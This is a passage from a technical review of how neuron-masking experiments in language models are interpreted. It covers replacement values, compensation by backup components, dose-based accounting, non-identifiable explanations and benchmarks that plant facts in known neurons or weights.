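In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) also chose zeroing. Its effects varied much less between models than those of mean ablation. They trained 54 reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, to prefer helpful answers, harmless ones or both. The reward models were based on small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models. Tanwar and Atanasova then masked the 10% of neurons with the highest average activations on the relevant data. In models trained for harmlessness,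 zeroing these neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 12 points on harmlessness tests and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests.

Stable results are useful for comparing models, but they don't show that zeroing measures the right thing. Neurons chosen for high average activations are likely to have a large constant part, which zeroing removes in every model. Mean ablation removes only the variation around the mean, and the importance of that variation may really differ between models.

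A simpler explanation for the selective pattern is that the mask made the reward scores noisier. On the tests that compare two answers, noise would move scores towards the 50% expected from guessing, and nearly all of them moved that way. The harmlessness-trained models' score on refusing unsafe requests fell from 98.7% to 71.2%, while their score on answering safe requests that sound alarming rose from 5.8% to 32.8%. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons inhibit the opposing objective, but the rise is weak evidence for this because noise would also raise a score that started far below chance.

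Sometimes the choice of replacement mainly changes the effect of masking random neurons rather than the selected ones. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61 points, and zeroing random units lowered it by 1.68. When activations were replaced with an average value instead, accuracy fell by 7.88 points for the selected units and 5.82 for the random ones. The gap between selected and random units therefore shrank from 5.9 points to 2.1, almost entirely because masking the random units did more damage.

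That study used an unusual average, a single number calculated over all the units in all layers. In five of the seven models it was so close to zero that replacing activations with it was practically the same as replacing them with zero. The extra damage from masking random units must therefore have come mainly from the other two models, GPT2-XL and Gemma. It averaged 4.1 points over the seven models, which amounts to about 29 points shared between those two. A value that is typical of the whole model can be far from typical for a particular unit, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of replacing each unit's activation with its own mean.

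### Masking only part of a neuron's range

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, replace an activation with zero only when it falls within a certain range. They argue that a neuron may respond to several concepts at different strengths. For each concept, such as sports news, they calculate the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activation, then zero only the activations within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean. If the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.2, they zero activations between 0.5 and 1.5 and leave an activation of 2.0 unchanged.

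Their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream near the end of the model. In Llama-3.2-3B, they masked the 30% most active for each concept, about 920 of 3,072. Before masking, the model had a perplexity of 7.0 on Wikipedia text and scored 53% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The table compares masking whole coordinates with masking only the range. Its last column gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on the other concepts in the same dataset.

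| Concepts | Perplexity, whole / range | MMLU, whole / range | Fall on other concepts, whole / range |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 12.8 / 8.0 | 51.0% / 53.3% | 66.0 / 48.4 |
| Emotions | 11.6 / 8.1 | 52.6% / 52.6% | 69.6 / 59.4 |
| Encyclopaedia categories | 12.2 / 7.9 | 50.7% / 53.5% | 91.2 / 66.3 |

Both masks lowered accuracy on the target concepts by almost the same amount, for example by 93 points on news topics. Range masking lowered MMLU scores less on two of the three datasets and harmed general text prediction less on all three. But it was still far from specific, since accuracy on the other concepts fell by 48 to 66 points.

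Part of the improvement follows from the design. The range covers nearly all of a coordinate's activations on the target concept, so the two masks are almost identical on text about that concept. On other text, the range mask leaves some activations unchanged, so it should do less damage even if the ranges have no special meaning. A useful control would zero the same coordinates just as often on other text, but in ranges unrelated to the concept.

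The overlap between concepts suggests that the ranges matter somewhat. In Llama, two concepts' activations overlapped by more than 75% in 42% of comparisons for emotions, 28% for news topics and 24% for encyclopaedia categories. Range masking helped more when concepts overlapped less, reducing the harm to other concepts by 10, 18 and 25 points respectively. Three datasets are too few to establish a trend, but this is the order one would expect if activation strength carried information about the concept.

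Haider and colleagues also replaced activations with their averages on Wikipedia text. For the encyclopaedia categories, replacing whole coordinates this way raised perplexity by 7.4 to 8.8, compared with an average of 5.2 for zeroing. Replacing activations only within the range raised it by less than 0.7. In this case, limiting when the mask applied affected perplexity far more than using the mean instead of zero.

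## Which neurons in the set matter, and how the rest of the model compensates

A mask that changes a model's answers shows that the masked neurons matter as a group, but not that each of them matters or that no other set would have had the same effect. Neurons may also matter even if masking them changes nothing, because later components may have made up for the loss.

A common example comes from Cammarata's essay. The model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. Goodfire used an attribution graph, a map of how components contribute to an answer and to each other, to find a "Lion King" group of 18 neurons. Without these neurons, the model answers "Simba". According to Yavuz, the probability of "Scar" was 0.24 after Goodfire removed the group and 0.91 after it removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

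The riddle takes two steps, from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar, so answering "Simba" suggests that the model lost only the second step. But Yavuz found that smaller models often give the intermediate answer when they fail such questions, even without any intervention. If Qwen3-32B tends to make the same mistake, many kinds of damage might change its answer from "Scar" to "Simba", and removing 18 random neurons does too little damage to test this. Yavuz also points out that Goodfire's public account doesn't explain why the group has 18 neurons, what replaced their activations, or what happens when only some of them are removed.

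### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

In his second study, Yavuz tried to answer the last of these questions for his own set of neurons. He wrote 20 questions that each lead from a subject through a "bridge" to an answer. For example, "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?" leads through France to Paris. Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B could answer nearly all of the single steps but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. Yavuz kept the questions for which a model got both steps and the combination right with a logit margin of at least 1 between the answer and the bridge.

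He patched neurons instead of removing them. While the model answered the combined question, he replaced the neurons' activations at the last token with those from a question about the first step alone, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" He chose 12 neurons for each question, much as he had in his first study. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets (2¹²), so he could test them all. A subset "flips" the answer if patching it gives the bridge a higher logit than the right answer.

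| Model | Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer, median (range) | Flipped answers with two non-overlapping subsets that each suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 neurons (1–6) | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 2 neurons (1–8) | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 2 neurons (1–7) | 7 of 8 |

Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. When the three models wrote out their answers with all 12 selected neurons patched, they began with the bridge in 9, 9 and 8 cases. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that made the model prefer Simba had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In all three models, the effect grew steadily with the number of patched neurons and did not jump when a particular group was complete.

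These neurons carry more information about the question than the 12 from Yavuz's first study, which gave nearly the same signal whichever capital he asked about. Patching typically raised the bridge's logit by 4.1 and lowered the answer's by 3.7. He also patched the neurons chosen for one question in another, using that other question's own first step. This typically lowered the margin by only 9% to 18% of its starting value, compared with 152% to 189% on the question he had chosen them for.

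However, some of the effect comes from disruption alone. Activations from an unrelated combined question typically lowered the margin by 85% to 92%, although they were very unlikely to contain the right bridge. Yavuz therefore doesn't claim that the neurons encode only the bridge.

### Why the starting margin matters

Whether a set of neurons looks unique depends partly on how confident the model was. Suppose that patching each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin starts at 2.2, patching any five neurons flips the answer, and the 12 neurons contain two separate groups of five. If it starts at 4.8, flipping the answer takes ten neurons, and any two groups of ten must overlap. This overlap makes some neurons seem irreplaceable, even though each neuron has the same effect in both cases.

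Yavuz's results fit this explanation. Among the answers that the full group flipped, 13 of the 15 with a starting margin below 4 had non-overlapping subsets that could each flip the answer alone, but only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin did. He chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact contrast is weak evidence.

The starting margin explains only part of this. If the neurons' effects added up, two separate subsets that each wiped out the margin would together lower it by at least twice its starting value. In Gemma, five of the seven questions usable in all three models had such subsets, but the median effect of the full group on the seven questions was only 1.80 times the starting margin. So the subsets' effects seem to overlap. For at least two of the five questions, their combined effect must have been smaller than the sum of their separate effects, unless masking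 the remaining neurons raised the margin.

Yavuz's estimates cover at most 11 questions per model, and the models are far smaller than Goodfire's. He didn't test Goodfire's neurons, and he drew only one random group per question. His search favours neurons that matter individually, so it could miss neurons that matter only in combination, and neurons outside the 12 might also have flipped the answers. He identified the non-overlapping subsets from logits and didn't check what the models would write. He did check what Qwen wrote for four of the four-neuron subsets on the *Lion King* question. All four produced "Simba", but they all contained the same two neurons.

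### Strong neurons can hide weaker ones

Overlapping damage also makes it hard to tell which members of a large set matter. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) replaced groups of coordinates in the feed-forward blocks' output with baseline values while models did arithmetic. Replacing a group might turn many right answers wrong, but sometimes replacing just one of its coordinates caused most of these errors, and the others added little. They call this form of the problem "overtopping".

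Suppose masking one neuron makes 78 of 100 correct answers wrong, and masking nine others together makes 30 of those 78 wrong. Masking all ten makes 78 wrong. A researcher who then restored the nine while leaving the first masked would see no improvement and might conclude that the nine have no effect. Masking only those nine would show that they affect 30 answers.

Sovrano and colleagues use overtopping to search faster. They mask a large group of units and, if this has an effect, split the group and test the parts. This works because a strong unit's effect usually remains visible when its whole group is masked. Where they could compare the results with an exhaustive search, the method found 97.0% of the strongest units with an average of 2.14% of the computation. It can miss a unit when the rest of the group hides its effect, because it only splits groups that have an effect when masked.

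The number of neurons involved also varies with the behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B's choice of a word after "an" depended heavily on six neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject.

Facts seem to be harder to break. Shone and Dunlap found that breaking one usually requires changing many neurons for related concepts. They describe models as recalling facts along several paths, so masking one path might leave the answer intact even though that path normally contributes to it. A mask large enough to break the fact would probably affect other facts that involve the same concepts. If so, neither result would show that the model stores the fact in one small set of neurons.

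### Another set with the same effect

Yavuz looked for alternatives within a group of 12 neurons. Jiang and Zhang instead compared two sets from different searches in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (June 2026). They studied Mamba-2, a kind of language model without attention. Mamba models carry a compressed summary of the text from token to token, and a gate controls how strongly each new token changes it. The gates respond especially strongly to boundaries, such as the start of the text or a new line.

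In Mamba-2, channels that share a gate form a head. Jiang and Zhang looked for heads whose gates responded strongly to the start of the text but to no other boundary they tested. In the 2.7-billion-parameter version, 254 heads met this condition, about 5% of the total. They also searched for the heads with the highest activations, and this second set shared only 13 heads with the first. A random set of 254 would share about as many, since 5% of 254 is 12.7.

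Masking either set hurt the model's predictions of the first eight tokens of a text much more than masking random heads did. Masking the set with the highest activations did at least as much damage as masking the specialists, both in this model and in one with 1.3 billion parameters. A researcher who had run only one of the searches could have presented its result as *the* mechanism for handling the start of a text, with a large effect and a good random control to support it.

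The heads also seem to matter for a different reason from the one they were selected for. Jiang and Zhang found them using the input to their gates. Perturbing that input changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the same heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats.

These are heads rather than neurons, and the result doesn't hold for every model. In Mamba-1, where Jiang and Zhang could mask individual channels, the labels matched the effects of masking more closely. They also found no comparable collection of alternative sets in four Pythia transformers.

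Two sets that each cause damage when removed aren't backups for each other. If either could do the whole job alone, removing the other would do no harm. Mamba-2 apparently depends on both sets, so neither can be the sole location of the mechanism. Yavuz's non-overlapping subsets show that there is more than one place where patching can push the model towards the wrong answer. They don't show that the model could reach the right answer using only one of the subsets, because patching inserts misleading activations as well as removing the right ones.

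### When other components make up for a loss

True backups produce the opposite pattern, in which masking either set has little effect and masking both has a large one. Kevin Wang and colleagues first documented this in detail in work published in 2023, which studied how GPT-2 small works out who receives something. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers found "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. When they removed these heads, "backup name movers" took over.

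*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this compensation can hide. Removing the three main name movers lowered the logit margin between the two names by only 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. But removing them together with eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone. Someone who tested only the three main heads would have seriously underestimated their role.

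Also in 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed a layer of the language model Chinchilla 7B, later layers compensated. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Researchers now use the broader term self-repair.

Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied self-repair more systematically in 2024 and found at least two causes. One is normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before later components use it. If removing a component makes the stream smaller, normalisation enlarges what is left, including other signals that favour the right answer. The other is a few late neurons that normally counteract an earlier head and counteract it less when it is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

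### Masking again after the first removal

In July 2026, Gong and colleagues proposed a way to find the components that compensate for a particular loss. A simple case shows why the method has to mask a second component while the first is still masked. Suppose component A adds 2 to the margin, and component B adds whatever is missing from that 2. In the intact model, B adds nothing. When A is masked, B adds 2, so the margin doesn't change. Masking only B doesn't change the margin either, and neither does masking only C, a third component that has nothing to do with the task. B and C can be told apart only when A is already masked, because masking B then lowers the margin by 2, while masking C still has no effect.

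Conditional co-ablation measures this difference. It masks each candidate once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen primary set, then calculates how much the size of the candidate's effect grows. That size is based on the changes in all the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns high probability. In GPT-2 small, with the three main name movers as the primary set, the method needs two runs for each of the other 141 heads plus two reference runs, or 284 runs per batch of prompts.

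The score had an AUROC of 0.941 for distinguishing the eight known backups from the other heads. The best score that used only the intact model reached 0.665. An otherwise similar score that used only the model without the main heads reached 0.758, because it couldn't distinguish heads that had become important from those that already were. The first score's ranking was still far from perfect at the top, with an average precision of 0.557. Average precision reaches its maximum of 1 when all the backups are ranked above the other heads.

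Removing any three important heads might have produced similar results. To check, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the main name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. When they removed these sets instead, the AUROC for the known backups averaged only 0.40. They also removed the main name movers while fixing the outputs of the heads their method had found to their values in the intact model, so that these heads couldn't compensate. The margin fell sharply, which is good evidence that these heads sustain the behaviour.

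The method can only find backups for a set the researcher has already chosen, and Gong and colleagues tested it on attention heads rather than neurons. Its score also doesn't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, so a component that becomes more harmful after the first removal would rank as highly as one that becomes more helpful.

### Every mask as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that components can compensate for a loss without switching on. It proposes that these components respond to an earlier signal in the same way before and after masking, and that the mask only reduces the signal.

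Ahmad and colleagues tested this with pairs of statements that differ in one detail, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had to answer "True" or "False". The researchers identified a single neuron as the core of the judgement in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and two in each of the other models. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the opposite statement reduced the margin between the right and wrong verdicts by 53% to 57%. This swap reverses the neurons' signal, so if the margin falls in proportion to the change in signal, only removing the signal would reduce the margin by about half as much.

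Ahmad and colleagues put all such interventions on one scale. Let a be a neuron's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the opposite statement. The midpoint and the difference are

m = (a + a′) / 2 and Δ = a′ − a.

The midpoint is what the two activations have in common, and the difference carries the information about which statement is true. A replacement value v corresponds to a dose λ defined by

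v = m − (λ/2) × Δ.

Rearranging this gives

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

If v is the neuron's original activation a, then m − v is half of Δ and the dose is 1. If v is the activation from the opposite statement, the dose is −1, so the signal has its normal strength but is reversed. If v is the midpoint, the dose is 0 and the signal is gone.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so m is 2 and Δ is −2. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of 2 × (2 − 0) / (−2) = −2, which means the neuron's signal is reversed and doubled. The table also gives the doses for a pair with closer activations.

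| Replacement value | Dose if the activations are 3 and 1 | Dose if the activations are 2.1 and 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on the false partner | −1 | −1 |
| Midpoint of the pair | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | −2 | −20 |
| An average of 2.5 over many prompts | +0.5 | +5 |

Masking a neuron in the same way can thus remove, reverse or strengthen its signal, depending on the prompt. In the last row, mean ablation makes the signal five times as strong for one of the pairs. Zeroing also has opposite effects on the two statements in a pair. With activations of 3 and 1, its dose is −2 on the true statement and +2 on the false one, so it strengthens the signal that the false statement is false. If a benchmark had equal numbers of true and false statements, its accuracy could change little while the model got worse on the true ones and better on the false ones.

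Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later components respond to the dose. They define a component's contribution E as the amount by which the right verdict's margin falls when the component's activation is replaced with its value from the opposite statement. Both runs use the same dose. They found that

E = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the component contributes when the core's signal is absent, and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which pushes against the core's signal. One with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

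Suppose a counterweight has own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5. In the intact model, λ is 1, so the counterweight contributes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 and makes the right verdict less likely. If a mask removes the core's signal, λ is 0 and the contribution rises to 0.5. If the core adds 4 to the margin in the intact model and nothing after the mask, and the contributions are additive, the two components' total falls from 3 to 0.5, a loss of 2.5 instead of 4. The counterweight follows the same formula before and after the mask, even though it seems to have repaired 1.5 of the damage.

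To test the formula, Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line for each component using doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the component's contribution at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions were typically off by 9% of the component's range, and R² was between 0.65 and 0.91 in the four models. These results are evidence against a component that does nothing until the signal falls below some level and then switches on, but they don't rule out a gentle curve.

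Of 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. These proportions probably don't apply to components in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose candidates whose output vectors promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". They studied a single task with a one-token answer. They also found that the response levels off beyond a dose of −1, so the formula can't predict what happens when zeroing a neuron amounts to a dose of −20. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

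### Dormant backups or standing counterweights

The two accounts differ on what a compensating component does in the intact model. Gong and colleagues describe these components as dormant until the main ones are missing. Ahmad and colleagues think they already respond to the main signal, usually by opposing it, and that masking stops this opposition.

Some components could fit both descriptions. If own is 1.5 and γ is −1.5, the component contributes 0 at a dose of 1 and 1.5 at a dose of 0. It would seem dormant in the intact model even though its response to the signal never changes. So even if a component has no effect before the first mask, the mask may not have switched it on.

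The two methods could give different results for other components. The counterweight in the earlier example contributes −1 before the mask and 0.5 after it. This change offsets 1.5 of the damage, but the size of the contribution shrinks from 1 to 0.5. If masking the counterweight changed the logits by similar amounts, conditional co-ablation would give it a negative score and fail to identify it as a backup. If the first mask had instead been a dose of −1, the counterweight would have contributed 2 after the mask and its score would have been positive. The backups that a search finds may therefore depend on the replacement value used for the primary set.

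Both groups studied the name movers in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the main signal in steps and found that seven of the ten heads the signal could reach followed their formula, and all seven acted as counterweights. A steady response better explains the behavior of those seven heads. The other three might work differently. Nobody has yet shown that either account applies to the sets of neurons in most masking studies.

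### What an unchanged control score can mean

Compensation can also explain why masking spares a control benchmark, even if the model uses the masked neurons for it. Suppose that some neurons add 2 to the logit margin on both arithmetic and grammar questions. When the neurons are masked, later components offset 1.9 of the loss on grammar questions but none of it on arithmetic questions. Masking therefore lowers the arithmetic margin by 2 and the grammar margin by only 0.1. The neurons look specific to arithmetic, but they contributed equally to both tasks, and the results differ only because the model compensates on grammar questions.

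The control score could also stay steady because the control questions were easier for the model. Researchers can detect this by reporting the change in the margin as well as in accuracy. In GPT-2 small, for example, a fall in the margin from 2.57 to 2.29 might hardly change the number of right answers. But a stable margin doesn't rule out compensation, since compensation can keep the margin nearly constant.

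A more direct check is to mask the selected neurons and then search for components that now have a larger effect on the *control* benchmark. If the control score collapses when these components are also masked, but changes little when only they are masked, the first mask probably removed something that the control task normally uses. The comparison should include other initial masks that do similar damage, as in Gong and colleagues' experiment, because a weakened model may become sensitive to the loss of many other components.

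Researchers can also mask the selected neurons while holding the components suspected of compensating at their activations from the unmasked model. If the control score then falls, changes in those components had been keeping it up. Holding every later component fixed would also block the normal routes by which the selected neurons affect the answer.

Without such checks, an unchanged score on a suitable control benchmark shows only that the model can still do the control task when the neurons are masked. That may be enough for someone who wants to switch the neurons off in a deployed model. But calling them "arithmetic neurons" usually implies the stronger claim that they play no part in the control task when the model runs normally.

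## Systems whose contents are known, and tests by editing and retraining

Nobody knows where an ordinary language model stores what it has learned, so researchers can't check a localisation claim against the right answer. But they can try the same methods on a system whose contents they know, such as a computer chip or a model in which they have planted facts. To study storage without masking, they can also rewrite a fact in a model or retrain a model that seems to have lost one.

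### Transistors that stop one game

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the processor in an early Atari games console. The simulation reproduces all 3,510 of the chip's transistors. They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall).

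Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong because disabling it stops only that game. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that any program can use. The games' instructions aren't stored in the processor, which reads them from memory.

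A transistor could matter to only one game if, for example, it handles the carry into the highest digit of a sum and only that game adds numbers large enough to produce that carry. The simulation also covered only the start of each game. The same transistor might have mattered in a different game, or in the other simulated games a few minutes later.

Noise can't explain these results, because the processor is deterministic. Each game also served as a control for the other two, and the affected game stopped working entirely. If disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, the results form a perfect double dissociation, yet neither transistor holds any part of a game.

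Choosing transistors by their activity was no more reliable. Jonas and Kording plotted five of the transistors whose switching rate depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, and they knew from the chip's design that none of the five was directly related to brightness. Similarly, a study that picks neurons because they are more active on arithmetic questions could pick neurons that are not directly related to arithmetic.

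The comparison with language models is limited because a console keeps its programs in memory and runs them on separate circuits, while a transformer's weights both store information and compute with it. A neuron could therefore hold part of a fact, even though a transistor in the processor can't hold part of a game. The experiment shows that removing a part can selectively disable a capability even when the part stores none of it, but it doesn't show how often this happens in language models.

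Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have isolated one function, perhaps by making the processor repeat a single mathematical operation. A benchmark of word problems, like a video game, draws on many functions at once.

### Small networks with more than one right answer

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual tests pick out a single explanation even in a network small enough to search completely. They enumerated the candidate explanations for tiny networks that compute logical functions. Several different sub-networks reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single sub-network could have several interpretations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which discusses these results, notes that many incompatible explanations remained even among the smallest accurate sub-networks.

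A network built by hand can show how this happens. Its task is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, x and y, is true. It has four hidden units, each of which is either 0 or 1:

- P is 1 when x is true and y is false.
- Q is 1 when y is true and x is false.
- R is 1 when at least one input is true.
- S is 1 when both inputs are true.

The network outputs "true" if P + Q + R − S is at least 1. When only x is true, the total is 1 + 0 + 1 − 0 = 2, so the output is "true". When both are true, the total is 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the output is "false". The table gives the effect of masking different units.

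| Units set to zero | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| P, Q or R alone | None |
| S alone | When both inputs are true |
| P and Q together | None |
| R and S together | None |

The network computes XOR in two ways at once, so the computation has no single location. P and Q are sufficient together because they check two separate cases. R and S are also sufficient together, since they check for "at least one, but not both". Someone who masked one unit at a time would conclude that XOR is located in S, even though S only detects that both inputs are true and the network still computes XOR when R and S are both masked.

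*The Dead Salmons* calls a question non-identifiable when several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. More prompts of the same kind don't help, because each explanation will fit those too. The paper recommends using more varied interventions, such as swapping in activations from other inputs, and reporting every explanation that still fits the evidence.

Some researchers hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, even if tests cannot show which one. The paper argues that they still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. They could also say that the true description of the XOR network includes both methods. That seems right, but they would then have to give up the claim that one pair of units is *the* location.

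These networks are too small to show how many explanations a typical language model allows. They do show that the problem can occur even when the researcher has seen every unit and tried every input. The experiments on Mamba-2 and on Yavuz's 12 neurons found alternatives in larger models too.

### Explanations found in untrained networks

The dead salmon in the paper's title comes from a 2009 study. Researchers put the fish in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with a method common at the time. The analysis found areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested so many points in the scan, without correcting for the number of tests, that some appeared to respond by chance.

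*The Dead Salmons* describes a similar experiment on a copy of the language model BERT whose weights were random, so it had learned nothing. When this model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some measures of its activity correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe trained on its activations also predicted this better than chance.

Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, because its accuracy can be well above chance even if the network has no concept of a good review. Random weights scramble the input but keep much of the information about which words it contained, so the probe itself can learn that "wonderful" tends to appear in positive reviews. The paper therefore recommends comparing a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on an untrained network as well as with chance.

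Researchers could check results such as those in the H-Neurons study by running the same answers through an untrained copy of the model and training a new probe on the same labels. If that probe did nearly as well, most of the original probe's accuracy could have come from the words themselves rather than from anything the model had learned about its own errors.

The check is less useful for the masking step, because an untrained model has no arithmetic ability to lose. *The Dead Salmons* suggests several alternatives, including resetting the weights in one part of the network, using a partly trained version and shuffling the labels. In a masking study, a researcher could randomly split the questions in a contrast dataset into two groups, search for neurons that distinguish the groups and mask them. These neurons have no capability in common, but the search will still favour neurons that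 are very active or have large weights. If masking them causes the same selective loss as masking the "arithmetic neurons", the search method probably caused the loss.

One objection is that these problems are specific to particular methods and that better methods will solve them. The paper answers that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical controls. It also exempts exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses without yet claiming to have tested them.

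### Planting a sentence in chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, created test cases in which they knew where a model had stored a sentence. They took 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they took a separate copy of a model, chose 1% of its feed-forward neurons at random, and trained only the output vectors of those neurons until the model could recite the sentence almost perfectly. All the other weights stayed fixed, so everything the model newly learned was in the chosen neurons.

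The INJ benchmark, short for "injection", then tested whether five search methods could find those neurons. Each method selected 1% of the neurons in every layer. Three of the methods score neurons individually. Zero-Out masks each neuron in turn and measures how much worse the model recites the sentence. Integrated gradients was used to find the original knowledge neurons. Activations scores a neuron by how much it adds to the residual stream. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on shrinking networks, and learn which neurons the model can lose together while still reciting the sentence.

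The table gives the percentage of the planted neurons that each method found. Chang and colleagues don't report Zero-Out for the largest model.

| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Pythia (2.8B) | Pythia (6.9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 | 29.7 | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| Slimming | 48.1 | 19.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
| Zero-Out | 24.9 | 4.1 | 10.6 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
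| Activations | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Every method did better than chance. Each method selected about as many neurons as the researchers had used to store the new sentence, so the same percentages also give the share of its selections that were correct. In GPT-2 XL, however, about 96% of the neurons that Zero-Out ranked highest held none of the new sentence.

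Masking those neurons did make the model recite the sentence less well, so they were not necessarily mistakes. To say that a new variant of a virus is "also known as" something, a model needs neurons that handle grammar and common phrases, which it had before the researchers planted anything. Zero-Out finds the neurons that the model needs for the sentence, while INJ tests for the ones that hold what is new about it. The low scores roughly measure how much these two sets of neurons can differ.

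Planting the sentence in 0.1% of the neurons made it easier to find. When each method selected 0.1% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, Zero-Out found 14.3% of the planted ones and Hard Concrete found 47.5%. Each planted neuron presumably had to change more to store its share of the sentence, which made it easier to detect.

A second benchmark, DEL (for "deletion"), used text that models had memorised in ordinary training. Chang and colleagues collected 505 passages for each of two Pythia models. Given the first 32 tokens of a passage, the model could recite the next 48 almost word for word. For GPT-2 XL they found 105 passages, including poems, quotations, software licences and the digits of pi. Nobody knows where a model stores these passages, so the researchers masked the neurons that each method chose for one passage and checked whether the model forgot that passage and still remembered the others.

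Masking the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete chose in Pythia-6.9B made the model get 57.7% of the target passage's tokens wrong on average. But with every method, the model also could no longer recite parts of other memorised passages. Those passages are good controls because reciting them is the same kind of task in the same format. The result suggests that a small set of neurons can be very important for reciting one memorised text without being specific to it.

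INJ and DEL ranked the five methods in the same overall order, which had a 1 in 120 chance of happening if all orders were equally likely. This is some of the best evidence that masking is informative about storage. A search method that finds more of the neurons holding a planted sentence also tends to choose neurons whose masking does more harm to a natural memory. Still, when the sentence was planted in 1% of neurons, at least half of the neurons chosen by even the best method were wrong in every model. A strong masking effect in DEL therefore doesn't establish that most of the masked neurons hold the passage.

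### Planting data in individual weights

INJ is artificial because the model learns a single sentence while nearly all of it is frozen, whereas a model in ordinary training learns about many subjects at once. The LACUNA testbed from Boglioni and colleagues is closer to ordinary training. They mixed the details of 1,200 invented people, such as phone numbers and birth cities, with billions of tokens of general text. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the model. Text about a person could change only that group's weights, while general text could change any of them. The resulting models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, did about as well on general benchmarks as before.

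Boglioni and colleagues explain that using a search method to locate a fact in an ordinary model, and then testing other methods against that location, measures only whether the methods agree. The methods could all be wrong. In LACUNA, the researchers instead chose the location before the model saw the data.

Existing deletion methods mostly missed those weights. But when Boglioni and colleagues applied a simple deletion method to the right weights, it erased the data effectively and made them much harder to recover.

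LACUNA, however, assigned each group individual weights at random rather than a set of neurons. In a model with 2,048 residual-stream coordinates, a gated neuron has three vectors of 2,048 weights, or 6,144 in all, and about 307 of these (5%) belong to each group. Nearly every neuron therefore contains weights from all six groups, and masking it overrides all of them together. No choice of neurons could cleanly remove one group's phone numbers and spare another's, even though each group's data went into a known 5% of the weights.

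Failing to find a fact's neurons doesn't show that the fact is spread throughout the model's weights. Ordinary training probably doesn't spread facts this way, since it doesn't assign individual weights to a subject at random. But masking neurons can't reveal a pattern of storage that spans all of them.

### Training a model to keep a skill in one place

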